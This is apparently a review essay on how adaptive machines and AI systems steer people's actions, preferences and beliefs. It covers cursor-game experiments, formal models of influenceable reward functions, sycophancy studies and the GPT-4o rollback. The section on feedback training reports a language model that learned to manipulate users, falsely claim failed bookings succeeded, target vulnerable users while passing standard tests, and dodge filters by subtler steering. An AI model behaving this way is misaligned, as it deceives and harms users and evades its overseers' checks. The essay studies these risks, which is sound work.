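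Another group of 30 saw a small heat map of the costs at nearby cursor positions, calculated as if the machine would stay where it was. The map moved people's actions towards the Nash equilibrium, which was worse for them, and their cost rose at the intermediate speed. The map showed the current costs accurately but left out the machine's reaction, so it favoured the movements that look best when the machine doesn't move.

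### Experiment 2: a machine that estimates the person's reactions

In the second experiment, 20 new participants played ten pairs of 20-second trials. In the first trial of each pair, the machine followed the rule m = L·h, and in the second it added a small constant to m. It then divided the resulting change in h by the change in m to estimate how strongly the person reacts. Before the next pair, it set L to the best reply to a person who reacts that strongly.

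L began at 1. Against a person who always minimises the bar, the first estimate would be −0.2, meaning the person moves 0.2 units down when the machine moves one unit up. The best reply is then L = 1.17. Later rounds would give 1.26 and 1.30, roughly halving the distance to the predicted 1.35 each time.

Both sides' slopes ended close to the consistent-conjectures prediction, but their actions moved only part of the way toward it. Working back from the test statistics of Chasnov and colleagues gives an average final human action of about 0.25, around two thirds of the way from 0.2 to the predicted 0.276.

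The shift helped the person and hurt the machine, whose predicted cost more than doubled, from 0.020 to 0.043. The machine did worse after learning how the person reacts because it treated the measured reaction as a fixed trait, when the reaction was partly a response to the machine's own rule. The person adapted again to each new L, so the machine was always responding optimally to how the person had behaved in the previous round.

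### Experiment 3: a machine that tests its own rules

In the third experiment, the machine adjusted L without estimating the person's reactions. It played ten pairs of trials, each pair with two slightly different values of L. After each pair, it compared its cost in the two trials and shifted L in the direction that lowered that cost. Because the person had adapted to each rule during the trial, the comparison included the person's response.

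This procedure moved people most of the way to the machine's optimum. The test statistics imply that the average human action fell from about 0.17 to 0.04, where the theory predicts 0. The average slope L fell from 1 to about 0.53, significantly above the predicted 5/11 (about 0.45).

Chasnov and colleagues conclude that the machine can minimise its cost, because its final cost was not significantly different from zero (P = 0.07). This is weak evidence that the cost reached zero. They report 20 participants, but the t values, effect sizes and P values for this experiment are consistent with about 10 data points. With 20 data points and the same average and spread, the remaining gap between people's actions and those that minimise the machine's cost would have been statistically significant. The evidence that the machine steered people's actions is much stronger, because the final actions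 were very far from the Stackelberg equilibrium where play began.

The machine still steered people to its optimum when Chasnov and colleagues started L at 0, and when they placed that optimum at nine different points in turn. All three experiments gave similar results with cost functions of a different mathematical form.

### Whose cost falls

The person's predicted cost ranges from 0.060 to 0.144 across the four outcomes. The person's cost formula and instructions are the same in all four, so the difference comes entirely from how the machine learns. A person who tries hard and responds sensibly to feedback can therefore do well or poorly without any change in effort or ability.

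Whether a machine's fast learning helps the person depends on the circumstances. In Experiment 1, a fast-learning machine helped because it followed predictably, which let the person lead. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) proves a related result for repeated games with a fixed set of actions, where the opponent learns well enough to have no "swap regret". This means that, in hindsight, the opponent could not have done noticeably better by replacing every use of one action with another. Against such an opponent, the best long-run strategy is to play the Stackelberg leader's strategy in every round, so a player that adapts well can give the other side the lead.

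If Chasnov's machine had committed to a single action, as a leader of that kind does, its best choice would have been m = −0.08, with a cost of 0.016. By committing to a rule instead, it could reduce the cost to zero, because its action changed while the person was still choosing.

The same technique can also serve the person. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025) gave both sides the same cost but let only the person see it. In the simplest version, the machine alternated between two kinds of trial. In the first, it held m still and learned the person's preferred h from where the cursor settled. In the second, it let m rise and fall with the cursor, so the person could change m by moving h. The person then settled on a compromise. If m started at 0.6 and the ideal was 0, the person would move h to −0.3, which would bring m to 0.3. The machine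 started the next round from this new value of m, and in theory its error halves every round. Its estimates converged on the person's optimum in all four versions of the experiment, which had 140 participants in total.

This helpful machine differs from the one in Experiment 3 mainly in whose cost the algorithm lowers. Both machines vary a rule and observe how the person responds, so someone who sees only their own screen may find it hard to tell them apart. The helpful version also shows that a machine in such a game can find what a person wants without asking them or reconstructing their cost function.

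These methods suit devices that read signals from muscles or the brain, since user and device normally share a goal. In *Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, Madduri, Yamagami and colleagues tested a related framework with 14 people who moved a cursor by contracting forearm muscles while a decoder adjusted how it translated the signals. The framework predicted where user and decoder would settle. Burden, who worked on both projects, suggests that in rehabilitation such a device could elicit movements that are hard to command (Gillam, 2026, *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*).

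A decoder does not always need to adapt, however. Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015) proved in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that, under their assumptions, a co-adapting decoder cannot outperform the best fixed decoder paired with a user who learns optimally. On this view, a decoder needs to adapt mainly because its designers do not know the best setting for each user in advance.

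### From a ten-minute game to months with a chatbot

Part of the game's structure applies well to chatbots. While a model's weights stay the same, its replies follow a fixed rule, as the machine's actions did within each trial of Experiments 2 and 3. Retraining changes that rule between conversations. A company that gives two versions of a chatbot to similar groups of users and keeps the one people use for longer is running something close to Experiment 3, with usage in place of the machine's cost.

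Some evidence suggests that people do most of the adapting within a session. In a coordination game described in *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (2026), human players became more successful as the game went on with all five types of partner. Of the AI players, only GPT-5.6-luna became both faster and more successful.

The assumption that the person has a known, fixed cost fails most clearly. The experimenters wrote the cost function and displayed its value on the screen, but a chatbot user has no assigned cost function. In some physical tasks, a machine can estimate a person's cost. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* describes a robot that helps with wrist movements while estimating the user's cost, and for one representative participant the estimates settled in about 20 seconds. It is much harder to tell what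 someone is minimising when they ask for advice about a marriage. Their preferences may also change over several months, partly because of the chatbot, which would shift the equilibria.

The model also assumes that the person responds to an immediate cost. The bar reacted to every movement almost at once, but a chatbot's effects can take much longer to show. Suppose a student has an assistant write all their essays, which frees their evenings but leads them to fail an exam months later. If the student responds only to the free time, the game might correctly predict that they will keep delegating, but delegating would not minimise their real cost. The heat-map experiment of Isa and colleagues supports this concern, because changing what people could see changed where they settled, even though their costs stayed the same.

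The experiments did not test whether the results hold over longer sessions. Ten minutes is enough for someone to learn how a bar reacts to a cursor, but too short to show whether people become bored, form habits or begin to suspect that the machine is steering them. Suspicion could matter a great deal, because a participant who understood Experiment 3 might accept a taller bar for a while to make the machine's preferred rules look bad. The machine could then anticipate this, and so on. Chasnov and colleagues mention this possible regress but did not observe it. Users who have months to experiment, and who can share what they learn online, are more likely to try such strategies.

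The restriction to low-dimensional actions is a problem for the procedure more than for the idea. Isa and colleagues simulated a game in which the person controlled 64 numbers and the machine 128, and speed had the same effect as before, but no people took part. Their 2025 procedure needs one trial for each slope plus one more, which came to five trials per update when each side controlled two numbers. With 64 and 128 numbers, a single update with one person would need 8,193 trials, or about 57 hours at 25 seconds each. A chatbot's replies are far more complicated. Its developer can get enough data by pooling many users, but for any one of them the machine's learning is then close to one-way influence.

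## Preferences that the AI can change

In the cursor game, the person's cost formula stayed the same however the machine steered their hand. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models AI systems that can also change what the person wants. In its example, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard this and order fast food. If the assistant is supposed to do what Alice prefers, it isn't clear whether her earlier or later preference counts. The question gets harder if the assistant had been soothing her worries about her health, because then it helped produce the later preference.

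### A reward function inside the state

The model extends the Markov decision process, the standard description of step-by-step decisions in AI. An ordinary decision process has states, actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over a given number of steps, called the horizon. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the state might be its position and the remaining dirt. The reward might be the amount of dirt it picks up, and nothing the robot does can change that measure of a good result.

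Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, meaning everything about the person that affects how they evaluate the AI's actions. Each value of θ has its own reward function, and the transition rule now covers both variables:

P(next s, next θ | s, θ, a),

where s is the state of the world and a is the AI's action. One action can therefore change the world and also the standard by which the person judges it. They call the result a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP.

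θ covers more than preferences. Beliefs, moods and hunger also affect how people evaluate things, so someone who no longer wants breakfast because they have just eaten it might count as having a new reward function. Carroll and colleagues accept this because the methods that infer rewards from people's behaviour cannot reliably separate these causes. The price is that the model doesn't distinguish a person whose tastes have changed from one who has learned a fact or fallen for a lie.

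In this model, the person adapts according to the transition rule, which Carroll and colleagues assume is known. The AI follows a policy that is already optimal for its objective, so the model leaves out how training finds that policy and how long it takes. The interaction contains a feedback loop if the policy's actions depend on θ, but if the AI takes the same action whatever the person's state, the AI influences the person and not the reverse.

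### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, Bob can be in a natural or an influenced state. At each step, the AI either shows him conspiracy theories, which puts him in the influenced state, or does nothing, which returns him to the natural one. The two Bobs score the AI's actions as follows:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
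| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Each row applies to every step, including steps at which Bob is in the other state. Natural Bob never wants to see such material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while influenced Bob always wants to see it, even if he loses interest. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have. Bob's situation is ambiguous in this sense because no policy is best by both rows.

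Suppose the AI maximises real-time reward, meaning that Bob scores each step according to his state at that moment. A recommender trained to maximise clicks over time does roughly this. Bob starts in the natural state, so the first conspiracy video scores −100. He is in the influenced state by the second video, and each video from then on scores 100.

| Horizon (steps) | Total if the AI always does nothing | Total if it always influences |
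|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Influencing Bob yields more total reward than doing nothing if the horizon is at least three steps. It yields 110 less at the first step and 90 more at each later step, so two later steps make up the loss. A stronger objection from natural Bob would only lengthen the required horizon. If the first video reduced the reward by 1,000 instead of 100, the required horizon would be 13 steps.

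One could argue that if Bob is truly horrified, his penalty should grow with the horizon, so that influencing him is never worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues answer that influenced Bob could then raise his own scores, and natural Bob could raise his penalty again, with no obvious place to stop.

Whether the AI influenced Bob depends on what would have happened otherwise. The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over sequences of reward functions that the person would have if the AI always did nothing. A policy influences the person if it leads to a different distribution. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy for that objective influences the person. If the AI did nothing, Bob would stay in the natural state, and real-time reward creates an influence incentive at any horizon of three or more. The AI need not intend the change or even represent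 it. For example, an objective that rewarded the AI for acting randomly would create an influence incentive if random actions changed the person.

Theorem 1 of the paper generalises the arithmetic. It concerns a person with two possible reward functions, in a world with finitely many states and no randomness, where the switch from the original reward function to the other is permanent. Suppose that after the switch some policy can earn more per step in the long run, scored by the new function, than any policy that avoids the switch could earn under the original one. Then maximising real-time reward creates an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough, because getting the person to switch sacrifices a fixed amount of reward, while the gain grows with every step. The theorem doesn't cover Bob's case, because he switches back when the AI does nothing, but the same reasoning applies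 to him.

The theorem applies whether or not the change is bad. A piano tutor who gets a reluctant pupil to love practising would also meet its condition. It is also enough for the person to become easier to please, even if they get nothing better afterwards.

In another example from the paper, the person's original self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the influenced self scores them at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction, so there is no normative ambiguity. Yet the policy that maximises real-time reward influences the person at every step except the last, because the influenced self scores both actions 20 points higher. Similarly, an assistant trained on ratings could increase its reward by making its users rate more generously. This result assumes that a point from one self is worth the same as a point from the other. Carroll and colleagues doubt this assumption, but it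 is built into any system that just adds up ratings.

### Whose evaluation should count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, most of which differ mainly in which version of the person scores each step. The last column gives the best policy for Bob if he starts in the natural state and the horizon is at least three.

| Objective | What it optimises | How it fails | Best policy for Bob |
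|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step, scored by the person at that moment | It pays to make the person easier to satisfy | Influence |
| Final reward | All steps, scored by the person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing | Influence |
| Initial reward | All steps, scored by the person at the start | Lock-in, and sometimes lasting unhappiness | Do nothing |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step, scored by the person as they would have been without the AI | It rules out improving on that person's judgement, and can still create influence incentives | Do nothing |
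| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that keep the natural evolution | It also rules out helpful influence | Do nothing |
| Myopic reward | Only the next step, scored by the person now | It ignores delayed harm and limits what the AI can do | Do nothing |
| Privileged reward | All steps, scored by one "correct" reward function | Somebody has to choose it | Depends on the choice |
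| ParetoUD | A policy that every possible self finds at least as good as inaction, and that cannot be improved for one self without making another worse off | Often only inaction qualifies | Do nothing |

Final reward is even more permissive than real-time reward. With a horizon of one, showing Bob a conspiracy video makes him score that video at 100, so natural Bob's objection never lowers the AI's reward.

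If everything is judged by the person's initial preferences, the AI can't gain by changing the standard. This works for Bob if he starts in his natural state, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy keeps showing him conspiracy theories. If a chance event returned him to his natural state, the AI would turn him into a conspiracy theorist again, over his current objections. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Periodically remeasuring his preferences may not help, because a locked-in Bob will ask for more conspiracy theories, and retraining the AI on that feedback will keep him where he is.

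An AI that serves a person's initial preferences can also lead the person to lose them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet even if it won't make him happy, but would hate it if he became one. An AI that serves his initial preferences keeps urging him to write, even after his preferences have changed and give every step a score of −10. The natural shifts objective also fails here, because it scores outcomes by the preferences Derek would have had without the AI, and he would have kept his ambition.

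A variant of the cooking game Overcooked has an explicit rule for how preferences change. A person and a robot make soup, and θ measures how much the person enjoys fetching onions rather than delivering plates, on a scale from 0 to 1. Every onion they fetch moves θ halfway towards 1, and every plate they deliver halves it. Someone who starts at 0 is at 0.5 after one onion and 0.875 after three. Each dish takes three onions but only one plate, so a person who prefers fetching onions can get more enjoyment from making it. A robot that maximises real-time reward therefore has a reason to block the plates until the person gives in, fetches onions and comes to like it. A robot that maximises initial reward instead has a reason to keep someone who prefers delivering plates from fetching any onions, in case their preference changes. This is a thought experiment, but the rule is realistic in that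 people often come to value what they have done.

In the most troubling example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which would energise her, or do nothing. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and inaction at 10, while energised Diana scores them at 100 and −100. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but Bob's scores are the same as hers, so no formula that uses only the scores can produce both choices.

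Carroll and colleagues concede that this result depends partly on what the model leaves out. A fuller description might include that conspiracy theories are false and that exercise is good for Diana's health. They doubt that anyone could list all such facts for an assistant that talks about everything. They are probably right, but adding a few could still be useful. For instance, whether the AI changed someone's mind by deceiving them seems important in almost every case.

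ParetoUD avoids the choice between selves by giving each of them a veto. Taylor, for example, is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Every possible Taylor agrees that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the AI may encourage either career. But with Bob and Diana, one self always objects, so the AI can only do nothing. An assistant built on this principle would do no harm by any self's standards, but it would be of little use to people who want help changing a habit.

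### Short and long horizons

A shorter planning horizon removes some of the AI's incentives to influence people. In Bob's case, influence benefits the AI only from the third step. An AI that looks only two steps ahead cannot discover a form of manipulation that takes ten, and it has less time to make up for the reward it initially loses by changing someone.

But a system with a short horizon also ignores delayed harm. For example, clickbait gets a click now but makes the user trust the recommendations less later. A system that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, whereas one that looks further ahead will usually avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. However, a longer horizon may make it worthwhile to encourage addictive habits, which take time to form.

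As the horizon grows, the same influence can become the better choice and later stop being so. In one of the paper's invented examples, doing nothing earns 1 per step. Influence earns −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each time and eventually becoming negative. Influence is the better choice at horizons from 6 to 15, and doing nothing is better at all others. A developer who tested this system only at horizons of 5 and 20 would find no problem.

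It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose videos one at a time, but it based each choice on how long the whole viewing session was likely to last. Carroll and colleagues argue that if engineers repeatedly retrain such a system on the results of its own choices, it can end up behaving like one that plans for the entire session. Its effective horizon is then the period the metric covers. Similarly, a company that rewards a chatbot's replies for bringing users back next month has chosen a horizon of at least a month, even if the chatbot writes one reply at a time.

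### What happens when systems learn from users' approval

The examples so far prove that each objective can go wrong, but they contain no data on people or trained systems. One test case is feedback from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. If users rate every reply, training on the total resembles using real-time reward, and if they rate the whole conversation at the end, training on that rating resembles using final reward. Carroll and colleagues stress that these matches are approximate.

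Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the ratings of simulated users. After each round of conversations, they retrained it to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. The language model had been through safety training and mostly behaved well at the start. Within a few rounds it had learned harmful ways of getting approval:

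- It encouraged users who talked about their urge to take drugs, steal or be violent.
- When a booking tool failed, which the user could not see, it claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip.
- It agreed strongly with users' political views, however extreme.
- When users were wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks, and many more of them went ahead.

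In a further experiment on the therapy-like conversations, only 2% of the users rewarded harmful encouragement. The language model learned to recognise these users from cues in their background and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Telling the two groups apart earns the highest score because treating everyone the same would lose the approval of one group. This targeting also makes the harm hard to find. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than the original.

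Countermeasures helped only partly. Adding safety examples had little effect on the therapy-like conversations, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. Williams and colleagues also used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the false claims of success, but the model more often steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Similar problems appeared in Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

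Most of these experiments do not show preference change. The therapy-like and political conversations consisted of a single reply, so nothing the language model wrote could affect a later rating. The simulated users already wanted encouragement or agreement, and the language model learned to provide it. In the booking task, the users were misinformed, but their preferences stayed the same. Only the conversations about trying something harmful come close to the formal model of Carroll and colleagues, because the reply affected what the user did, and the user's experience affected later ratings. Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic because the harmful choice always led to a good experience.

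The experiments also did not test the prediction that longer horizons make influence more attractive. The main results come from horizons of one or two replies, and exploratory training over up to ten replies was too unstable to produce significantly more harm. The results better support the warning about short horizons, because serious harm emerged even when the system optimized only for the next rating.

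Simulated users may be easier to exploit than real ones, but OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o showed that real users' approval can mislead a developer too. Users who tried the update in small-scale tests before launch seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and the company's launch checks included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched it anyway, largely because of the users' reaction. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday night the company was changing the assistant's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The small-scale tests measured approval, which the update had also been partly trained on, so a good result was weak evidence that the replies were good for users.

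The episode is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Its early assessment was that these changes and the ratings together, rather than the ratings alone, weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The episode also doesn't show an influence incentive, since the update was in full use for only a few days and nobody has reported that users wanted different things afterwards.

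OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. This should help if users come to resent flattery, as they do clickbait. If flattery instead makes people easier to satisfy, or leaves them dependent on the assistant, a longer horizon would reward the assistant for changing them in this way, as in Theorem 1. OpenAI's later promise to block launches over bad behaviour, even when user tests look good, is the better safeguard because it doesn't rely on users' approval.

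Later work supports part of this concern. Kongsilp's simulated customers thanked an agent for tasks it had failed, and they misled training much as the users in the booking experiment did. But excessive agreement is not inevitable, since a few of the models tested by Jain et al. and Bhattacharjee et al. barely reacted to a user's history or profile. None of these studies measured whether users' preferences changed, and how validation affects users' beliefs is a separate question.

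### Steering how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that AI systems will influence people's preferences whatever their designers do, and that the aim should be to govern this influence. They describe preferences as layered (momentary wants, practical goals, and identity and values), changing over time, and partly constructed by people through what they do and the tools they use. They therefore treat alignment as a control problem in which the developer tries to keep a person's changing preferences on an acceptable path.

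Their model extends a DR-MDP by separating the person's beliefs, b, from their preferences, θ, and the AI's action, a, from the design of the interaction, m, such as how the interface frames the options. The next world state, preferences and beliefs each depend on the current values of all three, and on a and m. A trained policy chooses a, while designers and institutions choose m, so the model can in principle be used to attribute a change in a person to one or the other.

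The AI should improve the person's well-being over the whole path, as far as it can estimate it, but only within certain limits. Kanwal and Tran propose five, which they call meta-preferences. Bob's case shows how they differ:

| Condition | What it requires | Would it stop the AI from converting Bob? |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Little conflict between the person's wants, goals, identity and values | Not if he becomes a wholehearted believer |
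| Reflective endorsement | Little regret about the path, judged by the person's preferences at the end | No, because influenced Bob approves |
| Bounded influence | Only a limited departure from a baseline, both per step and in total | Yes, if the limits are tight enough |
| Epistemic integrity | No expected increase in factual errors that shape the person's preferences | Yes, if he comes to believe false theories |
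| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keeping the person's options open when it is unclear what they want | Perhaps, but the paper gives no formula for it |

Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, because the AI has already shaped the person who judges the outcome. It therefore needs to be combined with the other conditions. Bounded influence would protect Bob, but equally tight limits would stop the trainer from helping Diana. Epistemic integrity is the main advance because it can separate the two cases, using information about beliefs that the original model does not separate from preferences. Converting Bob requires him to believe false things, while the trainer can nudge Diana without misleading her.

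Bounded influence, as written, can miss large changes in a person's preferences. Kanwal and Tran average the person's possible preferences under the AI's policy and under the baseline, then limit the distance between the two averages. Suppose political preferences run from −1 to 1, and without the AI a person would stay at 0. A policy that is equally likely to push them to −1 or to 1 leaves the average at 0, so it satisfies the limit even though it is certain to make the person an extremist. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence would detect this change because it compares whole distributions. Measuring the distance for each possible outcome before averaging would also fix the problem.

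Every condition depends on choices that the paper leaves open: the baseline, the size of the limits, how to measure distance, and when the person looks back. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this and describe their conditions as one possible set. They suggest that the right comparison for an AI tutor may be a human tutor rather than no tutor. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for someone whose preferences are already developing in a harmful direction, as in addiction. These judgements are reasonable, but a developer can make almost any influence look small by choosing a baseline with nearly as much influence.

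The paper proposes no procedure for deciding who should make these choices, which is the harder question. Letting users set their own limits is attractive, and OpenAI already offers custom instructions and has said it is exploring ways to include broader, democratic feedback. But users set limits at a particular time, and their preferences may change later. If Alice can't cancel her first instruction, the assistant may lock her in, and if she can, the assistant gains from changing her mind. Keeping a cancelled limit in force for a week would protect her from a passing mood, but not from an influence that builds up over months. Leaving the decision to the company is risky because a change that is bad for users, such as growing dependence, may increase revenue. An outside body could set limits for everyone, but it would have to decide which changes in people's values are acceptable, and many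 people would object to that.

Epistemic integrity is the easiest of the conditions to measure, at least for questions with known answers. Researchers can ask users these questions before and after several weeks with an assistant and compare their error rates with those of people who used a different one. Preferences are harder to measure because the way a question is asked affects the answer. As Kanwal and Tran note, people judge the same medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, and their stated preferences can shift depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. A change in someone's answers may therefore come from how the questions were asked. Asking everyone the same questions in the same way, and comparing randomly assigned groups, would remove much of this problem.

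Researchers can also estimate a baseline for a group. In a randomised study before the 2018 US election, which Kanwal and Tran cite, people who gave up Facebook followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being than those who kept using it. The difference between the groups estimates Facebook's influence over that period, though people who leave after years of use may differ from people who never joined. Nobody can observe how a particular person would have changed without the AI. A company could therefore check whether its assistant shifts users' preferences on average, but could not verify that it had stayed within the limit for a particular user. To find a vulnerable 2%, it would need to look at subgroups separately.

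## A rational user and a chatbot that agrees

An assistant can change a person's beliefs without changing their preferences. In early 2025 Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and he followed the chatbot's advice to take more ketamine and cut ties with his family. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) calls such an episode a delusional spiral and cites almost 300 documented cases. The paper uses a model to test whether a spiral requires faulty reasoning by the user. The user in the model handles probabilities perfectly but starts with a wrong idea of how the chatbot chooses its replies.

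### One round of conversation

The conversation is about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe (the true answer in this example) or dangerous. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, drawn at random from her current belief. If she thinks it 60% likely that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60% of the time.
2. The bot draws two facts. Each points to the true answer with probability 3/5 and to the false one with probability 2/5.
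3. With probability π, the bot makes whichever claim best supports the opinion she has just stated, whether or not the claim is true. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence.

In step 3, the bot supports what she just said, and if she says the opposite next time, it supports that. The step isn't designed to convince her of either answer.

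Bayes' rule is easiest to follow with odds. The user multiplies her odds on the false answer by how much more likely the message would be if that answer were correct. A naive user assumes that the bot is impartial (π = 0), so a message pointing to the false answer multiplies these odds by (3/5)/(2/5) = 1.5, and a message pointing to the true answer divides them by 1.5. Opposite messages cancel, and only the surplus n of misleading messages matters. If she starts undecided, her confidence in the false answer is

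1.5ⁿ / (1 + 1.5ⁿ).

The user's confidence in the belief is 60% after one message, 88% after a surplus of five and 98.9% after a surplus of eleven. A surplus of twelve takes her past 99%, which Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic spiral because she might act on the belief, for instance by cancelling a vaccination.

### How often the user becomes certain of something false

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of eleven values of π between 0 and 1. With an impartial bot (π = 0), the user rarely became 99% certain of the false answer. This happened significantly more often even at π = 0.1, and in half of the conversations at π = 1. When π = 1, every reply echoes the user and gives her no information about the world, so she is equally likely to become certain of either answer.

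They also simulated a bot that departs from impartiality equally often but then makes a claim at random, whatever the user has said. For a naive user, the chances of false certainty within 100 rounds can be calculated from the rules:

| Bot | π = 0 | π = 0.5 | π = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errs at random | 0.7% | about 5% | about 23% |
| Sycophantic, may invent claims | 0.7% | about 30% | 50% |
| Sycophantic, true facts only | 0.7% | at most 6% | at most 15% |

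Comparing the first two rows isolates the effect of the feedback loop. The two bots behave identically toward an undecided user (π = 0.5), supporting the false answer in 45% of first replies. Once she is 90% sure of the false answer, the random bot still supports it 45% of the time, but the sycophantic bot does so 65% of the time. The gap between 5% and 30% therefore comes entirely from replies that follow her opinion.

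If p is her confidence in the false answer, the sycophantic bot's next message supports that answer with probability

0.4(1 − π) + πp.

When this is above one half, her belief tends to move further from the truth. The border is at p = 0.4 + 0.1/π, which is 60% for π = 0.5 and 90% for π = 0.2. For π below 1/6 there is no border, so even a user who is almost certain of the false answer tends to drift back. For π above 1/6, a user past the border tends to drift toward certainty in the false answer. Chance can still move a user across the border in either direction, so the simulations give rates rather than a sharp switch.

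The result is sensitive to step 1. People rarely contradict themselves from one message to the next just because they are only 60% sure. Suppose instead that the user always states the answer she thinks more likely, and π = 1. Then the first reply determines which answer she ends up believing, and she is certain of it after twelve rounds. Someone who starts at 60% confidence in the truth would never end up certain of the falsehood, whereas under the rule of Chandra and colleagues about 26% of such users do. They assume that the user learns ideally, and they make a separate assumption about how she chooses what to say.

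### A bot restricted to true facts

The first remedy prevents the bot from inventing anything. The bot still draws two facts and, when sycophantic, reports whichever one better supports the user's view. This resembles a chatbot that looks up and cites sources but is still rewarded in training for approval. The rate of false certainty falls a great deal but still rises with π, and it is significantly above the impartial baseline even at π = 0.1.

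True facts can mislead the user because she doesn't see the ones the bot leaves out. If she says vaccines are dangerous, an always-sycophantic bot can find a fact that supports her unless both facts it has point to safety, which happens 36% of the time. So 64% of the facts she hears point to danger, although only 40% of all facts do. If she says vaccines are safe, just 16% of the facts she hears point to danger.

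A user who understood this could correct for it. When the bot agrees, she should multiply her odds by only 0.84/0.64, or about 1.31, instead of 1.5. When it disagrees, she should divide them by 0.36/0.16, or 2.25, because disagreement means that neither fact supported her. The naive user uses a factor of 1.5 in both cases, so she overrates agreement and underrates disagreement.

Restricting the bot to the truth also raises the level of sycophancy at which false certainty becomes self-sustaining, from π = 1/6 to about 0.42. Chandra and colleagues use 50–70% as an order-of-magnitude estimate of π for leading models, based on earlier tests. If that is right, even truthful bots would be above the higher threshold.

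The estimate is uncertain, though, because the tests did not measure π directly. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites the same tests, in which models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases but dropped a correct answer for an incorrect one in only 14.7%. If the second number is closer to π, current models would be just below even the lower threshold.

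### A user who knows the bot may flatter

The second remedy is a warning. The informed user knows the bot's strategy but not the value of π. She starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and after each reply she updates her beliefs about both the question and the bot. If the replies keep matching her opinions, she infers that π is high and discounts what the bot says. With a very sycophantic bot, she tends to stay near 50% because she has learned that its replies are not very informative.

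Informed users become certain of the false answer less often at every level of sycophancy, but the rate is still significantly above the baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5. It declines from about 0.6, because such constant agreement is easy to detect. Combining both remedies still leaves rates significantly above the baseline from π = 0.2 upwards. For informed users, the truthful sycophant is more dangerous than the one that makes things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selecting among true facts leaves fainter statistical traces than making facts up does.

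The risk that remains for informed users is small, which is easy to miss in a list of significant differences. The chart for naive users has a scale that runs to 60%, while the one for informed users stops at 1.5%, according to PPC Land, a trade publication. Probability theory explains why the second figure is so low. A user who starts undecided and has a correct model of the bot, including how likely each π is, can reach 99% confidence in a false answer in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over those values of π. Some errors are expected at 99% confidence even without a chatbot.

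The large rates therefore come from the naive user's mistaken belief that the bot is impartial. This qualifies the title's claim about ideal Bayesians, because she updates flawlessly but from a false assumption about the source. The small remaining rate could still matter, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. But the summary that warnings do not eliminate the problem may understate how much reason the model gives to warn users.

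Warnings may work much less well for real users than in the model. Allan Brooks came to believe that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. He and Torres both suspected their chatbots of sycophancy but kept spiralling. Some people in other studies noticed the flattery and liked it. The model's informed user also knows exactly how often facts support each side, which nobody knows about a new theory of physics.

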